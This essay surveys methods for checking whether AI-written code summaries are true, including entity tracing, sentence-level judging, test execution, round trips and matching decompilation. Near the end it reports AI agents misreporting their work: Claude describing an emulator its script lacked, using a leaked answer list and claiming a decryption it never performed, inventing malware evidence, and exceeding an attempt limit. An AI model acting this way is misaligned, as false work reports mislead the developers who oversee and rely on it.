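A reader who can't rely on a model's confidence can compare its statements with the code, but this is slow. In *ETF* (Maharaj, Munigala and colleagues, 2024), experienced Java programmers checked models' summaries. Each summary took them half an hour or more at first, partly because they had to consult online documentation. The paper's Entity Tracing Framework (ETF) automates the comparison by looking up each name that appears in the summary. ReFEree, a method from April 2026, goes through the summary sentence by sentence.

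### How ETF traces names

An entity, for ETF, is a named thing in a program, such as a function, a variable, a class or a data type. The check has four steps:

1. A parser lists the entities in the code.
2. A language model lists the entities in the summary. A simple word search would not do, because words such as "list" and "while" can be either code or plain English. Some models list entities that the summary never mentions, so ETF removes those.
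3. ETF matches the two lists by spelling. If the summary mentions an entity that is not in the code, every sentence containing it counts as unsupported.
4. For each entity on both lists, ETF collects the sentences that mention it. A language model then decides whether they describe the entity correctly.

One wrongly described entity is enough for ETF to mark the whole summary as hallucinated.

The Java function `getJobID`, for example, takes the name of a job and always returns −1. The model Granite-20B wrote that the function connects to a database, looks up the job's ID and stores `jobStatus` in a variable. The spelling match can catch `jobStatus`, which is not in the code. Catching the false claim about the database takes a language model, because the name `getJobID` does appear in the code.

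ETF matches by spelling, so if `PreparedStatement` appears in a summary as "prepared statement", ETF may not recognise it as an entity and may never check the summary's description of it. ETF can also wrongly flag a summary that correctly spells out something the code leaves implicit.

### Four causes of false summaries

Maharaj and colleagues had the programmers assign each false description to one of four causes:

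| Cause | What the code does | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| reliance on names | `getJobID` always returns −1 | it retrieves the job's ID from a database |
| missing knowledge | `getString` declares that it may stop with a database error | it checks whether the results are missing and, if so, raises that error |
| complex code | a function hands back a broken connection after an error | it does this if the variable `success` is false |
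| misleading natural language | a function reads single words separated by semicolons | it expects pairs such as "name=value;" |

The last error came from a commented-out line containing a pattern for such pairs, which Llama 3 70B described instead of the pattern in use. The mistake about `success` is barely an error, because the code sets `success` to false where it handles the broken connection.

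Complex code was the most common cause, followed by missing knowledge. But the programmers inferred these causes from finished summaries. Unlike Shen and colleagues in the Face/Off experiment, they did not test the causes by renaming anything. The causes also overlap. When code calls a function defined elsewhere and the model has no knowledge of that function, the name is almost the only clue to what it does. The programmers found such cases ambiguous. They also counted uninformative variable names as a form of complexity, so names played a part in more than one category.

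### How well ETF works

The dataset contains 411 summaries of real Java code by seven open models, with 9,933 descriptions of individual entities. Eight programmers judged them. Two groups independently checked 222 of the summaries, and their agreement was 0.72 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The programmers found at least one false description in 130 summaries (32%), but only 3% of all the descriptions were false, so a typical summary with an error was still mostly true.

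Maharaj and colleagues compared ETF with giving a model the code and the summary and asking it to find the errors. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged errors that are real with the share of real errors caught. They also calculated F1 for the true summaries and averaged the two scores. A perfect average is 1.

| Judge | Asked directly | With ETF |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | 0.73 |
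| Gemini 2.0 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.24 | 0.41 |

On this dataset, calling every summary false would score 0.24, and calling every summary true would score 0.41. So most models that were asked directly did no better than if they had given the same answer every time. GPT-4o seems to have called nearly everything false. The prompt may have contributed to these results, since it told the models to list the wrongly described entities and didn't mention that there might be none. ETF's lead would probably be smaller if the direct prompt were better.

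GPT-4o's score of 0.73 corresponds to catching roughly 70% of the false summaries, with about four in ten of the summaries it flagged being correct. It was much worse at finding the exact error. It scored 0.61 on individual entities, which on the full dataset would mean that it found a little under half of the false descriptions and that about four in five of the descriptions it flagged were correct. False descriptions are so rare that even a small rate of false alarms produces more wrong flags than right ones.

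### Why shared words can't settle truth

BLEU and ROUGE compare a summary's wording with a reference, usually the developer's comment, and never look at the code, so they can rank a false summary far above a true one. Suppose the developer described the `average` function as "returns the median of a list of numbers". ROUGE-1, the version that counts single words, would rate two other summaries like this:

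| Summary | True? | Words shared | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| returns the mean of a list of numbers | no | 7 of 8 | 0.88 |
| sorts the values and picks the middle one | yes | 1 of 8 | 0.13 |

The reference may also be poor. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), Crupi, Tufano and colleagues had people rate summaries of 99 long Java functions from 1 to 5 for how much of the code's content they covered. The developers' comments averaged 2.97, and summaries by OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo averaged 4.68. When a developer's comment is the reference, a better summary loses points for differing from it.

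### How ReFEree judges each sentence

ReFEree needs no reference summary. Its developers began by collecting typical errors. They had three models summarise 100 functions, and three people found 384 inconsistencies in the 300 summaries:

| Kind | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| name | 14% | the summary mentions `should_exclude`, but the function is called `should_remove` |
| type | 15% | a function supposedly returns a package's name as text, but it returns the package itself |
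| functionality | 35% | a function supposedly merges nested collections, but it merges only the top level |
| irrelevant context | 33% | the summary explains what the UTC time standard is |

The remaining 3% were minor problems such as repetition. "Irrelevant context" covers both unsupported claims about the code and true but unnecessary statements, such as the one about UTC. A low ReFEree score therefore doesn't always mean a summary is false.

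Before judging a summary, ReFEree collects information from the rest of the project. If the code calls `return_package`, for instance, only that function's definition shows what it returns, and it may be in another file. ReFEree maps how the project's functions, classes and variables are linked, then looks up the ones that the code uses directly. For outside libraries, it uses their documentation.

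It then splits the summary into sentences and asks a language model four yes-or-no questions about each, one for every kind of inconsistency. The final score is the share of answers that report no fault:

score = answers without a fault ÷ (4 × number of sentences)

One test summary had five sentences about `convert_to_idn`, a function that rewrites web addresses containing non-English characters. The summary named the wrong library function, described the result as a list when it is text, and added a remark about web crawlers. ReFEree checked each sentence for four kinds of fault and reported nine faults in those 20 checks, for a score of 11 ÷ 20, or 0.55. Human raters gave the summary 3 out of 5. ReFEree flagged the same three sentences as the raters, but in two of them it reported all four kinds of fault where the raters had marked only two.

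*ReFEree* compares 13 earlier measures with human ratings of 2,055 summaries. A correlation of 1 would mean that a measure moves exactly in step with the ratings, and 0 that the two are unrelated. These are averages of three kinds of correlation:

| Method | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| BERTScore | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| G-Eval (a language model rates the whole summary) | 0.40 | 0.41 |
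| ReFEree without project information | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| ReFEree | 0.46 | 0.48 |

The word-based scores had almost no relationship to the human ratings in Python and only a weak one in Java. Most of the improvement came from having a model look at the code at all. For the Python summaries, checking sentence by sentence added almost nothing until ReFEree also had access to the rest of the project. Extending that access from one link away to two lowered the Python figure slightly, to 0.45, probably because it brought in irrelevant code.

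A correlation below 0.5 is still modest, although ReFEree's individual yes-or-no answers matched the human labels 93% of the time. The correlation may be modest partly because ReFEree gives every fault the same weight, while the human raters considered how badly an error would mislead a reader. If the only fault in a ten-sentence summary is a false statement of the code's purpose, ReFEree gives the summary 39 ÷ 40, or 0.975.

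### One summary under both checks

Suppose a model wrote this about the `average` function, and suppose both methods could handle it (the published version of ETF reads only Java):

| Sentence | True? | What it takes to catch the error |
|---|---|---|
| "`average` sorts `numbers` and stores the result in `ordered`." | yes | |
| "It checks `cache` first, to avoid sorting the same list twice." | no | ETF finds no `cache` in the code |
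| "`middle` holds the middle value." | no | the judging model must notice that `middle` holds a position |
| "The result is the mean." | no | ETF has no name to look up; ReFEree's judging model must recognise a median |

A summary could avoid the two errors about `cache` and `middle` but still misstate the function's purpose: "`average` sorts `numbers` into `ordered` and returns the item at position `middle`. The result is the mean." It names every variable and describes each one correctly. ETF would probably pass it, because the false second sentence contains no name from the code. ReFEree does examine that sentence, but if its judging model flagged only the wrong purpose, the summary would still get 7 ÷ 8, or 0.88. If the model relied on the name `average` and missed the error, the summary could get full marks.

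Neither method checks for omissions. A summary that correctly called the result a median but left out how the code handles an even number of values would pass both.

### When the judge is also a language model

The model that judges a summary may make the same mistake as the model that wrote it. GPT-5.4 missed the routines that Claude had invented for Turbo Pascal, and Maharaj and colleagues saw similar failures. Llama 3 70B described a Java function called `int16` as if Java had a data type of that name, as C# and Go do. Several judge models, including some from the Llama and Granite families, missed this error. Judge models also often accepted false statements about functions or libraries that the code used but didn't define, because they inferred what these did from their names.

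Neither study measured how often a judge repeats the writer's error. That would require several judges, some related to the writer and some not, to check the same natural mistakes. ReFEree's main test is particularly weak here because ChatGPT wrote the summaries and proposed the labels, and the judge was another OpenAI model. Three people corrected the proposed labels, and the proposals don't seem to have distorted the final labels much, since people who labelled summaries from scratch chose the same labels 89.5% of the time.

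Crupi and colleagues tested whether judges favour their own work. Five models rated 1,163 summaries, including their own, and nine people rated the same summaries. GPT-4-turbo overrated its own Java summaries by only 0.13 points out of 5 for content, and overrated most other models' summaries by at least as much. But a model that doesn't favour its own summaries can still misread the code the same way when judging a summary as it did when writing it. The ratings also measured how much of the content a summary covers, so a thorough summary with one false sentence could still score well.

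Another of their experiments comes closer to testing whether a description is true. They gave models a description and a function, asked whether the function matched the description, and checked the answers by running tests. GPT-4-turbo accepted half of the Java functions that failed the tests. In a sample of cases where models wrongly rejected a function, the most common reason was hallucination, such as criticising a statement that wasn't in the function. GPT-4-turbo also switched from accepting to rejecting 21% of correct Java functions and 36% of correct Python functions after harmless changes, such as renaming a variable or reordering two independent lines.

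Variable names can also sway models that judge code. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) found that models gave higher marks to code with long random variable names, whether or not the code was correct. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) covers other possible biases, including a bias toward assertive comments.

Newer models have not clearly improved on the ratings task. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, repeated it on the same 1,163 summaries with Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. These figures show agreement about content, where 1 is perfect:

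| Judge | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| one person compared with the other two | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

This is surprising, because the newer models are far better at programming. But the models were scored against human ratings, so a model that noticed an error the people had missed would score lower for it. The newer models may still be better at spotting false statements. *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (2026), a review, lists several studies with much stronger agreement between models and people, though they too mostly measured general quality. In one, GPT-4o agreed with experts 94.6% of the time on whether a summary was trivial and 72% on whether it was sufficient.

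### Planted errors and natural ones

ETF's scores come from mistakes that models made without being told to. ReFEree instead prompted ChatGPT to put at least one false sentence into each summary, because ordinary summaries contained too few errors, and too few of some kinds, for a thorough test.

Planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones. ChatGPT's instructions listed the same four kinds of error that ReFEree checks for. Summaries with planted errors also sometimes reveal that the errors are deliberate. One summary in the test says that a function uses `isNullOrEmpty`, "which is actually not a real method" in the library concerned. A natural error usually comes from a misreading of the code, and a similar model acting as judge may misread the code in the same way.

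Nobody appears to have run the same checker on both kinds of error, so the size of the difference is unknown. ETF's and ReFEree's published scores can't be compared because they measure different things. ReFEree's developers also tried it on 183 comments written by programmers, where its correlation with human ratings fell to 0.30. That test is little evidence of how well ReFEree catches errors, since almost all the comments were accurate, with an average rating of 4.94 out of 5.

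*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence on natural errors from a related task, in which AI agents tell developers what they did after finishing a programming job. Of 435 reports, 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. The researchers then had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra check 2,356 claims in two ways. When they simply asked it to find any unfaithful claims, it caught 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Their own method, FaithDetector, has the model identify each claim and compare it with the record of the agent's work. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

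One of the false claims described code. The agent reported that a list had "infinite scroll", meaning more items load as the user scrolls down, but the code loaded them only when the user clicked a "Load more" button. FaithDetector caught this, but the simple question did not. Most of the other claims were about the agent's work, such as whether it had finished a task or a check had passed. The record often contains direct evidence about these, so the method might catch fewer false claims about what a piece of code is for.

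## Checking a description by running the code

ETF and ReFEree depend on a language model's reading of the code, and that model may misread it the same way the writer did. A computer running the code follows the instructions whatever the names in it suggest. But it can't run a prose description, so someone first has to turn that into tests or a new program.

### Tests written from a comment

Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024), in *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution*, had three models write comments for 180 Java functions and checked all 540 comments by hand. At least half of the comments by StarCoder, an open model, contained a false statement, as did about a third of GPT-3.5's and a fifth of GPT-4's. They then tried nine existing ways of spotting false comments, including BLEU and asking the model itself, on GPT-3.5's comments. None gave significantly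 different results for true and false comments.

Their own method has three steps:

1. GPT-3.5 extracts testable statements from the comment, in the form "when this happens, the function does that".
2. It writes three tests for each statement. It sees the function's name and parameters but not the code inside, which could otherwise influence the tests.
3. The computer runs the tests on the real function.

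According to one comment, a function returns `null`, Java's word for "no value", when given an unknown column name. GPT-3.5 wrote a test that called the function with the name "UnknownCol". The function stopped with an error instead, so the test failed. A failure like this is more useful to a reader than a low score because it shows which statement is false and gives an input that disproves it.

But GPT-3.5 also wrote bad tests. Another comment correctly warned that a function was no longer supported and might disappear in a future version. GPT-3.5 took this to mean that the function would do nothing, and the test failed because the function still worked. Kang and colleagues therefore treat each result as a piece of evidence and combine the results with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities:

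odds that the comment is true = odds before testing × (p₁ ÷ p₂)^passes × ((1 − p₁) ÷ (1 − p₂))^failures

Here p₁ is the chance that a test from a true comment passes, and p₂ is the chance that a test from a false one does. Suppose these are 80% and 60%. Each pass then multiplies the odds that the comment is true by 1.33, and each failure halves them. If the odds start at 2 to 1 in favour, one pass and three failures change them to 3 to 1 against. In the experiment, the method worked best when one failure counted for more than ten passes, probably because a single false statement makes a comment false even if the rest are true.

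Given one true and one false comment, the method would rank the true one higher about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With one possible cut-off, it would remove 46% of the false comments and keep 72% of the true ones. These results are modest and cover only false statements about behaviour. Kang and colleagues left out false claims about what the developers intended, because tests can't settle them. For example, one comment said that a function accepts every compression method on a list. The developers supported only four of them, but nothing in the code showed this.

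*METAMON* (Lee, An and Yoo, 2025) describes a system that first runs the code and records what it returns, then asks a model whether each result fits the documentation. In one example, a function should have returned "line" for the input "line.separator", but a planted bug made it return "ine". The system also asks the model about the opposite claim, that the result is *not* "ine", because a consistent model should reverse its verdict. In the test, 72% of the mismatches the system reported were real, and it found 48% of all the real mismatches.

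*CASCADE* (Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of bad tests. A model reads a function's documentation and writes tests and a new version of the function. The system reports a mismatch only if the existing function fails a test that the new one passes. It discards any new version that fails a test the existing function passes. In one Java library, the documentation of `startsWithAny` wrongly said that the function ignores case. A test based on this would check that "HELLO World!" starts with "hell". The existing function fails that test, and a new function that follows the documentation passes it.

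Kiecker and colleagues tried this on about 70 functions whose developers had later corrected the documentation, and on the corrected versions:

| Check | False descriptions caught | Correct descriptions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| tests only | 41 | 27 |
| tests and new code | 15 | 2 |

The two remaining false alarms occurred because the tests and the new code relied on the same wrong assumption about something the documentation did not specify. In a more realistic mix, with nine correct descriptions for every false one, only 39% of the reports were right. Still, the system found 13 previously unknown mismatches in real projects, and developers have fixed 10 of them.

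### The round-trip check

Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, had a model describe a piece of code and then write new code from the description alone, apart from the lines around the gap. They wanted to compare models without paying people to write test questions, but the method also tests descriptions. The score is an average:

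score = (1 ÷ (D × P)) × the sum of sim(new code, original) over all the new versions

The model writes D descriptions of the original code, then P new versions of the code from each description. If the original has tests, the similarity score, sim, is 1 for a version that passes them all and 0 for any other. Allamanis and colleagues used three descriptions and one version from each.

Here is what could happen with three descriptions of the `average` function, which returns the middle item of a sorted list. The table shows what each program returns for three test lists:

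| Description | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 9 | 1, 2, 9, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (original function) | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| "calculates the mean" | 2 | 4 | 5.5 |
| "finds the median" | 2 | 2 | 5.5 |
| "sorts the list and returns the item at half its length, rounded down, counting from 0" | 2 | 2 | 9 |

If the only test is the list 1, 2, 3, all three descriptions pass and the score is 1. Adding 1, 2, 9 makes the description based on the mean fail, and the score falls to 2/3. Adding the four-number list makes "finds the median" fail too, and the score falls to 1/3. The check counts an omission like this one, about lists of even length, the same as a false claim.

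The only description that passes every test paraphrases the steps and never mentions a purpose. It might still pass if it ended with "which gives the mean", since a model that followed the steps would write the right code anyway. A round trip therefore checks whether a description contains enough information to rebuild the behaviour, but not whether it states a purpose or whether that purpose is correct.

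Allamanis and colleagues point out that a model could even get a perfect score by repeating the code as its "description". They limited descriptions to 128 characters, which prevents this for long passages, but the paraphrase of `average` would still fit. But paraphrases fail if they miss a step. Gemini Pro wrote three descriptions of a few lines from a Python library: a paraphrase that left out a condition, a good summary and a hallucination. Only the code written from the good summary passed.

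The second model may also guess the code without the description, for instance from a function's name. To measure this, Allamanis and colleagues replaced the description with "TODO: Implement." and subtracted the resulting score from the original. On a set of small Python problems, DeepSeek-Coder scored 40.2% with its descriptions and about 10% without them, so the descriptions accounted for 30.4 points.

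### Marking students' explanations

Smith and Zilles (2023), in *Code Generation Based Grading*, had already used a round trip to mark exam questions like the ones Lister and colleagues studied. GPT-4 wrote a function from each student's explanation, and the answer counted as correct if the function passed all the tests. Agreement with teaching assistants' marks was moderate, at 0.58 out of 1, across 6,380 answers to 42 questions.

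In most disagreements, the answer passed the tests but the assistants had marked it wrong. One question showed a function that returns the mean of a list. An answer that described it as dividing the sum of the elements by the length of the list passed, but the assistants wanted the answer to say that the function finds the average. The tests and the assistants agreed more on longer functions, which are hard to paraphrase line by line in a short answer.

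Some good answers failed. For example, one function returns the part of a text between two markers, which it receives as the parameters `y` and `z`. When an answer contained the phrase "in between y and z", GPT-4 wrote code that looked for the letters y and z. The assistants understood the answer because they could see the original function.

In *Explaining Code with a Purpose*, Denny (2024) tried the approach in an introductory programming course, partly to teach students to write prompts. *Counting the Trees in the Forest* (2025) examines whether dividing a student's explanation into segments can help classify their level of understanding, which a pass-or-fail grade can't do.

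### Newer round trips

*SONAR* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) turns the round trip into a set of scores for summaries. A model writes a new function from the summary and the original function's name and parameters. Another program then generates inputs, so nobody has to write tests. It runs both functions on these inputs and counts how often the results match.

Dristi and Dwyer agreed on which summary was more correct in 84 pairs, and the score matched their choice 96% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which only read the code and gave each summary a mark, matched it 60% and 51% of the time. Ties may explain part of the gap, because equal marks didn't count as a match. Still, an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the new functions, so running the code seems to have helped more than using a stronger model to read it.

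They also measure abstraction, to detect summaries that only paraphrase the code. Three models each write three functions from the same summary, and the score rises the more the nine functions differ. The paraphrase of `average` would lead to nine near copies, while functions written from "finds the median" could use different methods. Functions written from "does something with a list" could differ even more, so a high abstraction score means little unless the summary is also correct. Most recent models scored between 0.75 and 1 for correctness but only 0.25 to 0.5 for abstraction. Gemini often listed a function's steps and reused words from its code.

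Whole files are much harder. Arman and Molybog (2026), in *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents*, had Gemini 3.5 Flash describe and then rewrite 11 files from a Python mathematics library. On average, the new files passed 32% of the original tests. Only the shortest file, at 48 lines, got a perfect score, and its description was about one and a half times as long as the code. Four files scored zero, usually because the new file contained a syntax error or tried to import something that didn't exist. Either fault stops every test from running, so a zero is weak evidence that the description was false.

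### Matching decompilation

Compiled programs allow a stricter check. Fans who reconstruct the source code of old video games write a function in C, compile it and compare the result with the machine code in the game. The function "matches" only if the two are identical. A match requires the right version of an old compiler with the right settings, which people often find by trying plausible combinations.

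Models are well suited to this work because they get a clear result after every attempt. One developer had Claude work through the functions of *Snowboard Kids 2*, a Nintendo 64 game, in a continuous loop. Claude was supposed to give up on a function after ten attempts but sometimes made dozens.

A match is better evidence than any set of tests, because if the complete rebuilt program is identical to the original, it behaves the same on every input, including those nobody thought to try. A match also rules out invented routines, just as the search for two bytes ruled out Claude's invented Turbo Pascal code.

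The check can't confirm names or comments, because the compiler drops them. A C version of `average` would normally still match if someone renamed it `count_words` or added a comment saying it returns the mean. Even the code may differ from what the original programmer wrote, since `x + x` and `x * 2` can compile to the same instruction. Someone who hears that a project matches its game byte for byte could easily trust its comments too, even if nobody has checked them.

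### Agents that can run programs

By 2026, models could work as agents that use disassemblers and run programs themselves. In a September 2026 post, the French security company Quarkslab described giving Claude small protected programs and asking it to recover the text hidden in them. Claude Opus 4.6 did most of the work, and Opus 5 handled the later sessions. The models had debuggers and an emulator, which imitates another type of processor, and had to produce a script that extracts the text.

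Some sessions produced the correct text and a script that actually extracted it. Recovering text from protected code took about 45 minutes on average, but Quarkslab gives no success rate. Claude usually avoided the hardest code by running selected parts of a program and reading the results.

In other sessions, the text was right but the account of how Claude had found it was false. The notes at the top of one script described an emulator, but the script contained none. It only printed the answer, which Claude had worked out earlier by translating a calculation into Python. In another session, Quarkslab had accidentally left a list of the hidden texts in Claude's workspace. Claude used the list, then described a decryption it had never carried out.

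All these answers would pass a test that only checked for the right text. A safer test would run the same script on a second copy of the program with different hidden text. A script with a stored answer would print the old text.

Claude also made false claims about what programs were for. Quarkslab had built protective checks into some programs, and these checks read files and tested permissions. Claude repeatedly described the programs as spyware or as malware that takes orders from a remote server, sometimes with invented evidence. Codex had made a simpler version of this mistake with the "backdoor". In another session, Claude took `sh2` in a file name, short for "string hider, version 2", to mean a 1990s processor and spent time looking for a way to decode that processor's instructions. According to Quarkslab, Claude's reports sounded equally confident whether the conclusions were right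 or invented.

*Stressing LLMs*, a post on the blog Hooked on Mnemonics Worked for Me, covers 102 runs from June 2026 with smaller models that people can run on their own hardware. Each test program decrypts the message "Hello, World" with a key that it calculates in a chain of functions. The models read the program through Ghidra, a free decompiler, and had to write a Python script that does the same. The tester's software then ran the script.

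Only 23 of the runs succeeded. The best model, the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, solved 11 of 15. Seven of the ten models never succeeded. Gemma usually solved chains of up to three functions and sometimes four, but failed with five.

The stronger models usually found the right functions, the encrypted message and the general method, but their scripts failed because of small translation errors. Two of Gemma's failures came from the same line, which adds two 32-bit numbers. If the sum is too large for 32 bits, C drops the extra digit, while Python keeps the whole number. In hexadecimal, C8E57B40 plus 40000000 is 08E57B40 in C but 108E57B40 in Python. Correcting that line made both scripts print "Hello, World".

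It would have been right to summarize the program as decrypting and printing a short message, even though the script was wrong. The error was obvious here because the script printed gibberish. If the program had calculated a price or a dose, a wrong number might have looked as plausible as the right one.

These runs can't show how the strongest models would do. The tester also improved the prompts during testing and used AI to write the analysis of the failures, so the comparison between models is rough.

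### Code that people can't test or shouldn't run

Tests cover only the inputs that a person or program has chosen. Allamanis and colleagues picked passages of code that the tests of 77 open-source projects run, then deleted each passage. For about 40% of the passages, every test result stayed the same. They excluded these passages because even a completely false description of one would have passed the round trip. Generating more inputs helps, but no general method can determine, for every pair of programs, whether they always behave the same.

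Often the code won't run because it needs other files, old libraries or a particular service. Kiecker and colleagues found 107 functions with false documentation but could get only 71 of them to run. Dristi and Dwyer had to rely on popular sets of programming problems because almost all the usual collections of code and descriptions contain code that won't run as is. Missing files can also make a true description look false. One of Kang and colleagues' tests needed a data file that didn't exist, so nearly all the tests of a correct comment failed.

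*CodeTD* (2026), a paper on detecting faulty code without executing it, points out that running the code can also be dangerous. Anyone who ran the fork bomb or the disguised delete command to check ChatGPT's explanation could have frozen their computer or lost their files. A disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer without access to anything valuable, reduces the risk. But a program may behave differently there, or do nothing until it receives a command from someone else's server. Sometimes running only the harmless part is enough, as when someone printed Coldwater's encoded command instead of executing it.
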